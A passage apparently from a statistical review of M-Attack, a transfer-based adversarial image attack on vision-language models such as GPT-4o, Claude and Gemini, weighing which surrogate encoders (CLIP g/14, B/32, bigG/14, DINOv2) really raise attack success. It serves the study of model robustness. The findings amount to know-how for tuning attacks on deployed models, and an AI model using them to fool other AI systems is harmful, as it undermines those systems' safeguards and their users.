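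| M-Attack without g/14 | GPT-4o | 95% to 66% | 5.6 |
| M-Attack without B/32 | Claude 3.5 | 26% to 3% | 4.9 |
| Two models added to four CLIP encoders | GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% to 75% | 2.1 |
| Two models added to four CLIP encoders | GPT-6 Astra | 60% to 73% | 2.0 |
| LAION B/16 to bigG/14, in a set of four | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% to 97% | 2.0 |
| DINOv2 S to DINOv2 B, in a set of four | Claude 3.7 | 59% to 63% | 0.6 |

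The first four differences are too large to be sampling error. They are also larger than the unexplained 18-point gap on Luna, and they come from older targets, whose answers should mostly vary less between runs. The differences also appear in the keyword scores, which do not depend on the 0.3 threshold. On GPT-4o, for instance, removing g/14 lowered the share of pictures with at least half the keywords matched from 54% to 29%. The patch-size effect on Claude 3.7 and the contributions of g/14 and B/32 to M-Attack are therefore real, although it is unclear why g/14 helps.

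The gains from adding two models are less certain because the results with four CLIP encoders vary so much between runs. However, similar gains on two related targets are more convincing than a gain on only one.

The bigG/14 result is weaker evidence than a difference of two standard errors would normally be, because Zhao and colleagues made 15 comparisons, testing the final set against five others on three targets. If the comparisons were independent and none reflected a real difference, the chance of at least one reaching two standard errors would be about 54%.

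The DINOv2 comparison, which comes closest to changing only the number of parameters, shows no detectable effect on Claude 3.7. If the true difference were the observed four points, an experiment would need about 2,300 independent image pairs per set to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
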